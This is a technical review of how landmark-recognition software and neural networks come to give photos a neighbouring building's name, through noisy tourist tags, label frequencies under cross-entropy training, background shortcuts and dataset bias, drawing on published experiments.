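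Their software searched Wikipedia for each combination instead of choosing between the candidates by counting. It opened the articles it found and kept only those with a picture that matched a photo in the cluster. This led to the article on the right arch. In the chapel example, "chapel" would pass the 15% threshold and be checked in the same way as "cathedral", even though fewer people used it.

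About 94% of the articles that passed the picture check were right, but they covered only 423 of 6,511 clusters. Small buildings often lack an article, or a picture from a suitable angle, so the check is least available for the clusters most likely to get a famous neighbour's name. A matching picture also doesn't prove that the article is about the building. The cluster for the Radcliffe Camera in Oxford matched both its own article and the one on the Bodleian Library. The second match is defensible because the Camera is part of the library, but an article about a cathedral would also pass the check for a chapel's cluster if its picture happened to show the chapel.

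Google's patents from the period describe other checks. *Landmarks from digital photo collections* (Adam and Zhang, 2013), filed in 2009, prefers names that several people used and drops names whose photos are scattered over too wide an area. It scores the rest by comparing how strongly photos match when they share a name and when they do not. This should work well against words such as "summer", but less well against "cathedral", since nearly all the photos with that name do show one building. Adam and Zhang warn that visual matching can go wrong where several landmarks stand in a small area.

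*Automatic discovery of popular landmarks* (Brucher, Buddemeier and colleagues, 2014), a patent filed in 2008, also describes software that lets people correct a cluster's name by hand and keeps the correction when it regroups the photos. Someone who knew the town could correct the chapel's name in seconds. Neither patent gives error rates or shows that Google used its method.

### Half a million photos of Paris

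*Visual Landmark Recognition from Internet Photo Collections*, by Tobias Weyand and Bastian Leibe, is the most thorough test of these steps together. They used 500,000 photos taken in central Paris, which they collected by location instead of keyword so that they did not favour famous landmarks in advance. They clustered the photos by appearance and named the clusters with the method of Simon and colleagues. They tested this on 2,987 other Flickr photos of buildings, paintings, windows and other objects, each with at least one match in the collection.

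Six people rated the top three names for each of 2,536 objects. They rated a name "good" if it accurately described what the cluster's central photo showed, and "ok" if it was at least helpful, such as a sculptor's name without the title of the sculpture. Each rating took 30 to 60 seconds, often because the rater had to search the web for the object's name.

The software picked a good object for 59.4% of the test photos but gave a good name to only 51.8%. If "ok" answers are also counted, the figures rise to 76.0% and 61.9%. A failed name could be a neighbour's name, a vague word or a private tag, and Weyand and Leibe do not count these separately.

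The paper calls naming the main bottleneck, which is true for windows and murals. Software recognises these easily because they are flat and people photograph them from similar positions, but the photos' tags rarely name them. Across all the test photos, however, the strict figures show that two earlier steps each lowered accuracy by about twice the 7.6 points lost in naming. When the software could search the full collection, the closest photo showed the right object 92.7% of the time. Keeping only the clustered photos reduced this to 75.7%, and choosing among the clusters reduced it to 59.4%.

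The net loss of 7.6 points understates how many correctly recognised objects got a bad name, because some tags gave a good name to an object the software had matched wrongly. For landmark buildings, the software gave a good name more often than it found a good object. Often the best match showed only part of the building, such as the door of Notre Dame, which people tag with the cathedral's name. Tagging a photo of something smaller with a famous name therefore helps when the photo shows part of the landmark, but does harm when it shows the building next door.

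Clusters with photos from more people got better names. Among clusters with more than 1,000 users, over 80% had a good top name. This helps heavily photographed landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower, but most things have far fewer photographers. Of the 12,776 clusters produced, only 3,088 contained at least five photos.

Clusters with more photographers may get better names partly because the most photographed buildings are also the ones whose names visitors know, and they are less likely to stand beside something more famous. Extra photographers don't correct a shared mistake. If a chapel's photos are tagged with the neighbouring cathedral's name more often than with its own, a simple count would still choose the cathedral's name from 1,000 photos tagged in the same proportions. A network trained on those labels would have the same wrong majority in its training data.

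### Drift towards the popular neighbour

A photo can get a neighbour's name even when every cluster has the right name. This happens through what Weyand and Leibe call drift, where the software matches the photo to several clusters and chooses the wrong one.

Clusters overlap in the system because a wide shot can belong to both the chapel's cluster and the cathedral's. A new photo of the chapel may match that wide shot, so both clusters become candidates. If the software chooses the larger cluster, it picks the cathedral's, because more people photographed the cathedral. The cathedral's tags may already be accurate, in which case correcting them would not help.

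Weyand and Leibe compared five rules for choosing the cluster. Picking the largest one that contained any match gave a good object for 57.1% of the test photos. Letting each matching photo vote for its clusters gave 59.4%, and following the single closest photo gave 60.4%. Estimating how much of the new photo overlapped with each cluster's central photo did best, at 63.7%, but needed the most computation. This rule accounts for what fills the frame, so it is less likely to follow a chain of matches from the chapel to its neighbour. Comparing the new photo only with the central photos took much less computation and avoided most of this drift, but it often found no match and scored 39.6%.

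Preferring the largest cluster worked particularly badly for panoramas, where the answer moved to a more popular view nearby that could leave out the original subject. It worked much better for whole buildings, where the largest cluster is often the right one.

The choice of rule mattered more as the clusters became finer. When Weyand and Leibe started the clustering from 1,000 or 10,000 photos, four of the five rules performed about equally well, and the central-photo rule did worse. With 100,000 starting photos, the software found many more small objects and the gaps between the rules widened. A finer search lets a modest chapel have its own cluster, but it also increases the number of neighbouring clusters that each new photo could match.

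## How a trained recognizer learns a wrong name

Software that names a photo cluster by counting tags gives the chapel its neighbour's name when most of the tags are wrong. A neural network trained on the same photos has the same problem, because standard training also steers it towards the most common label.

### The cross-entropy loss

A landmark classifier turns its scores for the names on its list into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, software compares these probabilities with each photo's label. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For N photos it is

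loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(label of photo i), summed from i = 1 to N

where p(label of photo i) is the probability that the network gives to the label stored with that photo. A photo adds nothing to the loss if its label gets a probability of 1, and adds more and more as that probability approaches 0. The software adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, usually going through the whole collection many times.

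The loss formula uses the photo's label, whether or not it is correct. When a photo of the chapel is labelled "cathedral", training lowers the loss by making "cathedral" more probable for that photo, and usually for similar photos.

In the chapel example, 45 photos of the chapel carry the label "cathedral" and 20 carry "chapel". (Photos with no place name drop out of the training.) Suppose nothing in the pictures indicates which visitors got the name right. The network then has to give all 65 photos the same probabilities, and its average loss on them is

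loss = −(45/65) × log p(cathedral) − (20/65) × log p(chapel)

| Probability of "cathedral" | Probability of "chapel" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.42 |

The loss is lowest when the network gives "cathedral" a probability of 69% (45/65). A network almost certain of the right name would have about five times that loss, and training would push it away from that name.

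This holds for any set of labels. If q(k) is the share of photos with label k, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ q(k) × log p(k) = −Σ q(k) × log q(k) + Σ q(k) × log(q(k)/p(k))

The first part depends only on the labels. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p(k) equals q(k) for every name. The network therefore does best by this measure when it reproduces the label frequencies it was given.

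Adding photos with the same mix of labels doesn't change the result, because the training loss has the same lowest point with 450 wrong labels and 200 correct ones as with 45 and 20. More photos can even make the correct name less likely to win. If visitors choose the wrong name 69% of the time, the correct name, "chapel", has about a 17% chance of winning the majority by luck among five labelled photos, but less than a 0.1% chance among 65.

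The argument describes an ideal case. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) point out in *Distributional Generalization* that cross-entropy training should be expected to yield accurate label frequencies in the limit of a very large network and unlimited data. Real networks have limited data and often fit individual photos one by one, and later experiments show how this changes the result.

### Uniform, class-dependent and image-dependent noise

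Researchers sort label noise by what the errors depend on. Under uniform noise they depend on nothing: every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, and the wrong labels spread evenly over all the other names. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write this for K names as

P(label j | true name i) = 1 − δ if j = i, and δ/(K − 1) if not

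Under class-dependent noise, the chance of each error depends on the true name. A noise transition matrix, T, records these chances. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a photo of landmark i carries the label j, so each row adds up to 1. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that the matrix need not be symmetric, and for neighbouring buildings it usually won't be. Visitors may call the chapel "cathedral" without anyone calling the cathedral "chapel":

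| What the photo shows | Labelled "cathedral" | Labelled "chapel" |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chapel | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The overall error rate can hide a row like the chapel's. Suppose the collection has 1,000 labelled photos of the cathedral and 65 of the chapel. Only 45 of the 1,065 labels (4.2%) are wrong. A network that always answered "cathedral" would agree with 98% of the labels and correctly name 94% of the photos, but it would never name the chapel.

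Under image-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies among photos of the same building. Suppose 25 of the chapel's labelled photos show its front door with a sign, and visitors labelled 17 of them "chapel". The other 40 show it from the square, and only three have the right label. The totals are still 20 and 45, so the matrix is unchanged. But a network that can tell the two views apart would learn to answer "chapel" with 68% probability for the front door and "cathedral" with 93% probability for the view from the square.

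Mathematical work on noisy labels often assumes that the labels still carry some information. For two names, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every image. The chapel example meets this condition, because 0.69 + 0.00 is 0.69. A well-trained network would give "cathedral" a probability of 100% for the cathedral and 69% for the chapel, and someone who knew the matrix could use that difference to tell them apart. But an ordinary classifier returns only the most probable name, which is "cathedral" for both, so labels that meet the condition can still lead to a wrong name.

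### When the wrong name wins

Whether the right name stays on top depends on how concentrated the errors are. Let δ be the share of a landmark's labels that are wrong, and c the share of those wrong labels that go to the most common wrong name. The right name has a share of 1 − δ and its strongest rival has δ × c, so the rival wins when

δ > 1/(1 + c)

If every error goes to the same neighbour, c is 1 and the wrong name wins once more than half the labels are wrong. If the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 names, c is 1/(K − 1) and the threshold rises to (K − 1)/K. The threshold is 90% for a list of ten names and more than 99.999% for the 203,000 landmarks in the collection of Weyand and colleagues. If the chapel's 45 wrong labels had named 45 different landmarks, "chapel" would have won with 20 labels against one for each wrong name.

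This arithmetic goes a long way towards explaining why some experiments find that networks tolerate enormous amounts of noise.

### Evidence that networks tolerate noise

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled images plus more and more images with random labels. A network still recognized over 90% of handwritten digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, accuracy was over 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network's top five guesses included the right answer over 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

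Even at these ratios, the right label was always the most common one. A random label is sometimes right by accident, so with 100 random labels for every correct one, each digit had its correct label in about 11 cases out of 101 and any particular wrong label in about 10. At 10 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the right label was twice as common as any single wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up.

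They also tested systematic noise. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made one wrong digit steadily more common until it was as likely as the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally common. They conclude that networks tolerate noise as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. The experiment stopped when the two were equally common, whereas in the chapel example the wrong name is far more common than the right one.

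Landmarks also have too few photos for wrong labels to cancel out in this way. To recognize 90% of digits, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples (roughly 200 per digit) when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 (roughly 1,000 per digit) when there were fifty. More than half of the landmarks in Weyand and colleagues' collection have ten photos or fewer, including any that are mislabelled.

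Rolnick and colleagues generated their noise artificially, but Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) used real noise in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*. They searched Google Images for the names of bird species, aircraft types and dog breeds, and trained networks on all the results. They compared these networks with ones trained on the standard hand-labelled collections.

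| Test set | Trained on hand-labelled photos | Trained on raw web results |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| FGVC (100 aircraft types) | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 80.6% | 78.5% |

Training on web photos gave better results in two of the four comparisons and nearly equal results in the other two. This is encouraging for landmarks, because recognizing them, like telling one warbler from another, depends on fine detail. But the web sets were much larger. Birdsnap had only 13% as many photos per species as a simple image search returned, so the comparison mixes the harm from noise with the benefit of extra photos.

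The kind of noise matters too. Krause and colleagues checked samples of 1,000 search results by hand and found that the share of pictures showing nothing from the category was highest for butterflies, at 34%. Typical examples were a map of a bird's habitat and a T-shirt with a dog on it. Such pictures needlessly take up some of the network's capacity, but they don't train it to call a sparrow a finch. Photos of one species labelled as another would do that, but Krause and colleagues could not count them directly. They used a network trained on the clean bird photos in place of an expert and found moderately more of this confusion in the web results than in the clean test set. They thought this confusion mattered more than the maps and T-shirts, and it is also closer to the landmark case.

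### Evidence that networks absorb noise

Networks can also learn labels that are unrelated to the pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. One network matched 100% of the random labels, but its accuracy on new pictures was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.20% of more than a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still matched all of them, and errors on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

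These results fit together better than their titles suggest, because Rolnick and colleagues added random labels while keeping the number of correct ones fixed, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, leaving fewer good examples. Neither result shows what happens when the wrong labels agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues do show that a landmark network's perfect match to its training labels is no evidence that the labels are right.

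The experiment closest to the chapel example is by Nakkiran and Bansal. They labelled CIFAR-10 pictures as either "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a network until it fitted every label and tested it on new pictures. Although the labels had never identified cats as a separate group, the network classified roughly 30% of the new cats as objects, and the other animals were largely unaffected.

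In another test, researchers relabelled a varying share of one class as a second class. An ideal classifier would label every picture of the first class correctly until the share passed half, and would then get every one wrong. The real network's error rate instead rose roughly in step with the share of wrong labels. The threshold at one half applies to a network that has learned how frequent each label is and reports the most probable one. A network that has fitted every label behaves more as if it picked at random from the labels given to that class in training. It would call about 69% of new chapel photos "cathedral", and it would still make many errors if only 30% of the labels were wrong.

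Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this for systems that copy the label of the closest training picture, so it also applies to a simple index search. The pattern did not hold when they stopped training early or used a weaker type of network that could not tell cats from dogs.

Random labelling errors are probably also easier to notice than systematic ones. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from a different random starting point. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures but gave different answers on new ones. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both. Disagreement between separately trained networks can therefore be a sign of random errors. But if nearly every photo of the chapel carries the cathedral's name, the wrong name is as consistent as a correct one would be, and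 the networks would presumably agree on it, though Attri and Guth did not test this.

### Real web noise at controlled rates

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared random label errors with errors from real image searches. They collected 212,588 pictures, mostly by searching Google Images for class names, and had three to five people check whether each label was right. They then replaced photos in two clean collections with wrongly labelled web pictures, at ten levels from 0 to 80%. For comparison, they made versions with the same shares of labels changed at random.

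The results for Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, show how much the type of noise matters. Each figure is the highest accuracy a network reached on clean test photos during ordinary training. "Pretrained" networks had already learned from ImageNet.

| Share of wrong labels | Random, from scratch | Web, from scratch | Random, pretrained | Web, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
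| 20% | 69.9% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 77.4% | 69.3% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 47.5% | 73.2% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 43.3% | 16.1% | 60.0% |

Random label noise did far more damage than the relative frequency of right and wrong labels would suggest. At 60% noise, the right label was still much more common than any particular wrong one, but each car model had only about 17 correctly labelled photos left. That was apparently too few for a network trained from scratch to pick out the pattern. Pretraining helped a great deal, and landmark systems often start from pretrained networks.

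Web noise did less harm, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong pictures resemble the right ones. Many also show things the network never has to name, such as the flies and other bugs among their wrong "ladybug" pictures. A photo of the chapel labelled as the cathedral is different, because the chapel is also on the list of names and users will ask about it.

The noise level in this experiment is 1 minus the tag precision, which barely reflects the chapel's problem. Only about 4% of the photos labelled "cathedral" are wrongly labelled, but 69% of the chapel's labels are wrong. At 5% web noise, the car network trained from scratch lost only 1.6 points of accuracy.

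Stopping training early is a common defence against noise. It relies on networks learning general patterns first and memorizing individual wrong labels later, which *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found and Jiang and colleagues retested. With 40% random noise, the pretrained car network's accuracy fell from a peak of 69.3% to 56.8% by the end of training, so stopping at the peak would have helped. With 40% web noise, it fell only from 82.2% to 81.4%, so stopping early would have helped little. A neighbour's name that appears on most photos of a building is itself a general pattern, so a network would probably learn it early.

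Work on raw Flickr tags has a similar gap. Izadinia and colleagues trained classifiers on them and got results comparable to training on a smaller hand-labelled set. Their method estimates how often people leave out a true tag, but assumes that any tag present is correct. They also tried allowing for false tags, but dropped this because it did not improve performance. That was reasonable for everyday concepts, where omissions were the main problem, but the method would treat the tag "cathedral" on a photo of the chapel as correct.

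### Noise that depends on the photo

Jiang and colleagues observe that real labelling errors on the web depend on the image. For example, a Honda Civic is easy to confuse with a Honda Accord when photographed from the side, but rarely from the front. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also treats image-dependent noise as a better model of real annotation errors than noise that depends only on the class.

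Image-dependent labelling errors affect the same items repeatedly. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares ten rounds of labelling under each type of noise, using linked records instead of photos. Class-dependent errors were spread evenly across the items in a class, while errors that depended on the individual item kept affecting the same ones. If this carries over to landmarks, asking more visitors to label the view from the square would mostly repeat the same mistake.

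Islam and colleagues tested how such noise affects training. They blurred or otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 pictures, had a pool of four networks label them, and used those labels for training. The errors were often concentrated in one class. Under one type of pixel noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed frogs. Photos of buildings near a famous one could be given its name in much the same way.

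Islam and colleagues compared their new sets, labelled by networks looking at damaged pictures, with an existing benchmark in which flawed networks had labelled undamaged pictures and got 48% of the labels wrong. Ordinary training reached 63.3% accuracy on that benchmark, and 59.1% and 60.6% on two of the new sets with similar error rates. The gap was much larger for Co-Teaching, a method meant to resist noise by favouring photos with a low loss, which scored 65.8% on the older benchmark but 42.8% and 44.9% on the new sets. Islam and colleagues explain that wrong labels which follow a pattern are easy to fit, so their loss is low and the method keeps them. The exact figures may not apply to labels from tourists, but the explanation should hold for any wrong name that many people share.

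There is little evidence from landmark photos. Ozaki and Yokoo (2019), in *Large-scale Landmark Retrieval/Recognition under a Noisy and Diverse Dataset*, trained networks to produce embeddings, using a loss related to cross-entropy that also depends on the labels. Wrong labels can therefore distort matching as well as naming, by pulling the embeddings of chapel photos towards those of the cathedral. Their best single network scored 31.8 out of 100 on a retrieval test after training on a cleaned version of Weyand and colleagues' collection, compared with 21.0 after training only on an older collection. But the cleaned version also had seven times as many landmarks as the older collection, so the gain cannot be attributed to better labels alone. A direct test would be to take photos of neighbouring buildings with known names, give a chosen share of them the neighbour's name, train a network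 on them, and measure how often it repeats the wrong name.

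## When the surroundings or the choice of photos mislead the recognizer

A network trained on correctly labelled photos can still learn to recognize a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. Suppose a cathedral and a chapel stand side by side between a large square and a river. Most people photograph the cathedral from the square and the chapel from the riverbank, and everyone labels their photos correctly. A network trained on these photos can get most names right from the paving and the water alone.

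Suppose it then has to name 1,000 new photos with the same mix of views:

| What the photo shows | Photos | Named correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral, with the square | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Cathedral, with the river | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Chapel, with the river | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| Chapel, with the square | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All photos | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The network calls the chapel the cathedral in eight of the ten chapel photos that include the square. This error barely shows in its accuracy, which is 97% overall and 95% for the chapel (247 of 260 photos). A rule that ignored the buildings and answered "cathedral" whenever a photo showed the square and "chapel" whenever it showed the river would score 95% on the same photos.

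### Rules that work until the view changes

As with the cows on grass, a test on pictures from the same source does not expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Both rules gave the right answer for every training picture, so the network had no way to learn from them that shape was the intended rule. Whether a network can take a shortcut also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual type for photos at the time, could not have taken this one.

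Surroundings are better evidence for a landmark than grass is for a cow, because buildings don't move. A river in the right place helps rule out a lookalike in another city, but it is much less useful for telling apart neighbouring landmarks, which share the same river and square. Movable things, such as market stalls and flags, are even worse evidence. A flag led Google's early landmark engine to wrongly name the New York Stock Exchange.

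A recognizer can also take a shortcut based on the building itself, such as its surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they depend heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape. A recognizer could similarly confuse two neighbouring halls built of the same sandstone, even if their outlines differ.

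### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test of background shortcuts is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had forest. Only 56 pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test pictures, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

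Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, weighted to match the mix of pictures in training, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest score. With standard training, a pretrained network averaged 97.0% but scored only 63.7% in the worst group. In another run, they trained the network until it classified every training picture correctly, including the rare combinations. It still scored only 60.0% in the worst group on new pictures, so it had probably memorized many of the rare examples instead of learning from them.

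Waterbirds contains some mislabelled birds, so this result alone does not prove that the background was to blame. A better test is to change how often the background matches the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this with their own versions of the collection in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and also tested the networks on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

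| Training pictures with the matching background | Worst group, usual test pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The more consistently the background matched the bird in training, the worse the network did when they didn't match. But all three networks did about equally well when the background was removed. They had learned what the birds looked like but gave the background too much weight.

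Photos with pasted-in birds are artificial, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used ordinary photos from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 photos from ten sites, then tested it on photos taken at those sites on other days and on photos from nine new sites. Biologists had labelled the animals, and the overall mix of species was similar in both tests.

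The network misidentified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested it on photos cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removed more than half of the errors, but the error rate was still over twice as high at new sites. Some of that gap must come from things other than the background, because lighting and camera angle can also differ at a new site.

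A building stays in one place, so the closest equivalent of an unfamiliar setting is a photo taken from an unusual side, in snow or at night. The bird and wildlife-camera results show that good accuracy on familiar views is weak evidence of good accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but they don't show how often unusual photos of a landmark are given the name of a nearby one.

### Collections that a network can tell apart

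Because of dataset bias, the network's accuracy on the chapel depends on where people photograph it from. If users took as many photos from the square as from the riverbank, accuracy would fall from 95% to 59% with no change to the network.

Nobody has a complete sample of what users might photograph, so researchers usually compare collections with each other. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 research collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The collections differed in more than subject matter, since the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, when it was given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

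Torralba and Efros also measured the harm by training classifiers to find pictures of cars using one collection at a time, then testing them on all six collections in the comparison. The average score was 53.4 out of 100 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others. The loss ranged from 7% for the classifier trained on the PASCAL collection to 73% for the one trained on Caltech-101. These classifiers predate modern neural networks, so the exact losses are out of date.

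A photo collection may mislead a recognizer in several ways, all of which could affect landmark photos. Collectors prefer certain kinds of pictures, photographers tend to take the same thing in the same way, and labellers use different names for it. The least obvious cause is what a collection contains besides the thing to be recognized. For three of the six collections tested, car detection scores fell by about 20% when the pictures without cars came from all six instead of one. A landmark system trained on few photos of ordinary buildings could similarly give a famous name to an office block.

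Much larger collections have not removed these differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with three collections of 12 million to a billion images each. YFCC comes from Flickr, while CC and DataComp come from the wider web. A modern network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible sets of three collections chosen from six. Even a network with about 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4% on the original three.

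As a check, Liu and He divided a single collection at random and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could do this only by memorizing individual images, which quickly became unworkable as they added more. The high scores therefore reflect real differences between the collections. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) finds, for example, that YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, while the web collections have more advertisements and other graphics.

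A network can learn to tell photo collections apart without misnaming buildings as a result. There is some evidence, though, that the choice of collection affects landmark recognition. Weyand and colleagues trained the same type of network on different landmark collections and tested it on their own photos. Training on Google's older collection gave a better score for naming landmarks than training on a cleaned version of the new one (33.3 against 27.3), but a worse score for retrieving matching photos (20.7 against 24.2). The collections also differ in size and number of landmarks, so these results do not isolate the effect of which photos people took.

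### Landmarks with five photos

Weyand and colleagues' collection covers 246 of the world's 249 countries and territories, but unevenly, because it relies on local Wikimedia volunteers. Churches are by far the most common type of landmark, followed by parks and museums. About 77,000 of the landmarks (38%) have five photos or fewer.

Uneven photo coverage can lead a recognizer to give a landmark its neighbour's name even when every label is correct. If no volunteer photographed a chapel that shares a square with a cathedral, the chapel's name will not be on the classifier's list, and the cathedral may be the closest match it can return. A system can avoid this by returning no name when its confidence is low, but a photo of the chapel that includes the square may still give "cathedral" a high score because the square also appears in photos of the cathedral.

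If a collection has very few photos of a landmark, it may also have no counterexample to a shortcut. Suppose 80% of all photos of a building include the square. In a random sample of those photos, the chance that every one includes the square is 33% for five photos (0.8⁵), 11% for ten, and practically zero for a hundred. The chance is higher if one volunteer took all five on the same visit. A network trained only on photos that include the square is in the same position as the network in the bird experiment that saw only matching backgrounds, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%.

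Volunteers' photos may also differ from those that users submit. Many of the photos on Wikimedia Commons come from Wiki Loves Monuments, an annual contest that asks for high-quality pictures of listed sites. For their test photos, Weyand and colleagues instead sent people out with smartphones to photograph selected landmarks. They mixed the results with pictures of other things, so that only 1.1% of the test photos showed a landmark. This makes the test closer to what a search engine receives, but it doesn't add any missing views to the training photos.

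### How wrong tags strengthen the shortcut

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied what happens when a collection has both a shortcut and wrong labels. They considered a simplified network with two possible names, large enough to memorize individual photos. Such a network can fit its labels either by learning the buildings and memorizing the photos with wrong labels, or by learning the surroundings and memorizing the photos whose surroundings suggest the other name.

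Let n be the number of photos, γ the share in which the surroundings match the true name, and η the share of labels that someone has switched at random. Learning the buildings leaves nη photos to memorize. Learning the surroundings leaves n × [(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]. The second number is larger than the first by

n × (1 − γ) × (1 − 2η)

For 1,000 photos with surroundings that match 95% of the time, this gives:

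| Labels switched at random | To memorize after learning the buildings | To memorize after learning the surroundings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 230 | 30 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

The difference is the advantage of learning the buildings, and it shrinks as the labels get worse. Buildings are usually harder to learn than a patch of water or paving. Qiao and Low prove that once this extra difficulty outweighs the advantage, relying on the surroundings gives a fit with smaller weights than relying on the buildings. Standard training tends to lead to fits with smaller weights.

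The advantage also grows with n, so more photos should help. Qiao and Low assume random errors, in which the right name stays in the majority for every kind of photo. Their result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that more photos with the same mix of labels do not correct a wrong majority.

Tourists' mistakes could do more damage because they may match the shortcut. People standing on the square are probably the most likely to call the chapel the cathedral. Suppose the training photos have the same mix as the 1,000 in the first table, and visitors give the cathedral's name to seven of the ten photos that show the chapel with the square. The rule based only on surroundings then agrees with 957 of the 1,000 labels instead of 950. The wrong tags turn most of the chapel's counterexamples into support for the shortcut.

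They also change which photos a collection contains. Software that gathers photos by tag will file those seven under the cathedral, leaving the chapel with only three views from the square. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) reports that some users contribute far more photos to YFCC than others. If a landmark has few photos, one person's album can determine both which views the collection includes and what names they are given.

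The experimental support is mixed. When Qiao and Low switched 10% of the training labels in a version of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 81.5% to 64.6%. Worse labels would have caused some of that loss even without a shortcut. Methods that resisted random errors on artificial pictures showed no clear advantage on real ones. Qiao and Low suggest that the combined problem of wrong labels and shortcuts may be less severe in practice, partly because pretrained networks need less training and so memorize less.

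*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) recommends adding label noise to weaken shortcuts. The method draws new random errors for every small batch of training pictures, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorize, as it would with a tourist's wrong tag, which stays the same throughout training.

### Training against shortcuts

One response is to train for the worst group instead of the average. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training photos into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and minimize

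worst-group loss = max over groups g of the average loss on the photos in g

The software gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss as training proceeds. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the software the rare groups more often achieved most of that gain, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group and 95.1% on average. A company that tracked only average accuracy would conclude that either change had made the software worse.

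Group-robust training works well only if something prevents the network from fitting every training photo, such as stopping early or penalizing large weights. Otherwise the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is little loss left to balance between groups. Without such limits, the method scored 41.1% in the worst group on a test of recognizing hair colour in celebrity photos, the same as standard training.

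The experiment with grey backgrounds suggests a fix that takes less computation. If a network has already learned to recognize the birds, it may only need to give different weights to the features it has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues took a trained network and retrained only its last layer, which combines the network's features into a score for each name. They used a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

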